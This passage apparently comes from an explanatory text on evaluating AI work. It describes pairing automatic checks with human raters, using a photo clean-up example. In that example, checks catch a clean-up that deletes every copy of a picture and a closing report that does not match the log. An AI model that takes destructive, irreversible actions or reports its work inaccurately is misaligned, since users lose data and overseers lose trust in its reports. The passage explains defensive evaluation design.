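Automatic checks cost little to run, but someone has to write new ones for each kind of task, and no program can check whether a story is engaging or a report is easy to read. A developer can use automatic checks and raters for different parts of the same task. In the photo example, one check could reject any clean-up that deletes every copy of a picture, and another could compare the closing report with the log. Raters would then choose only between accurate reports of safe clean-ups, so preferring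 the clearer one would do no harm.
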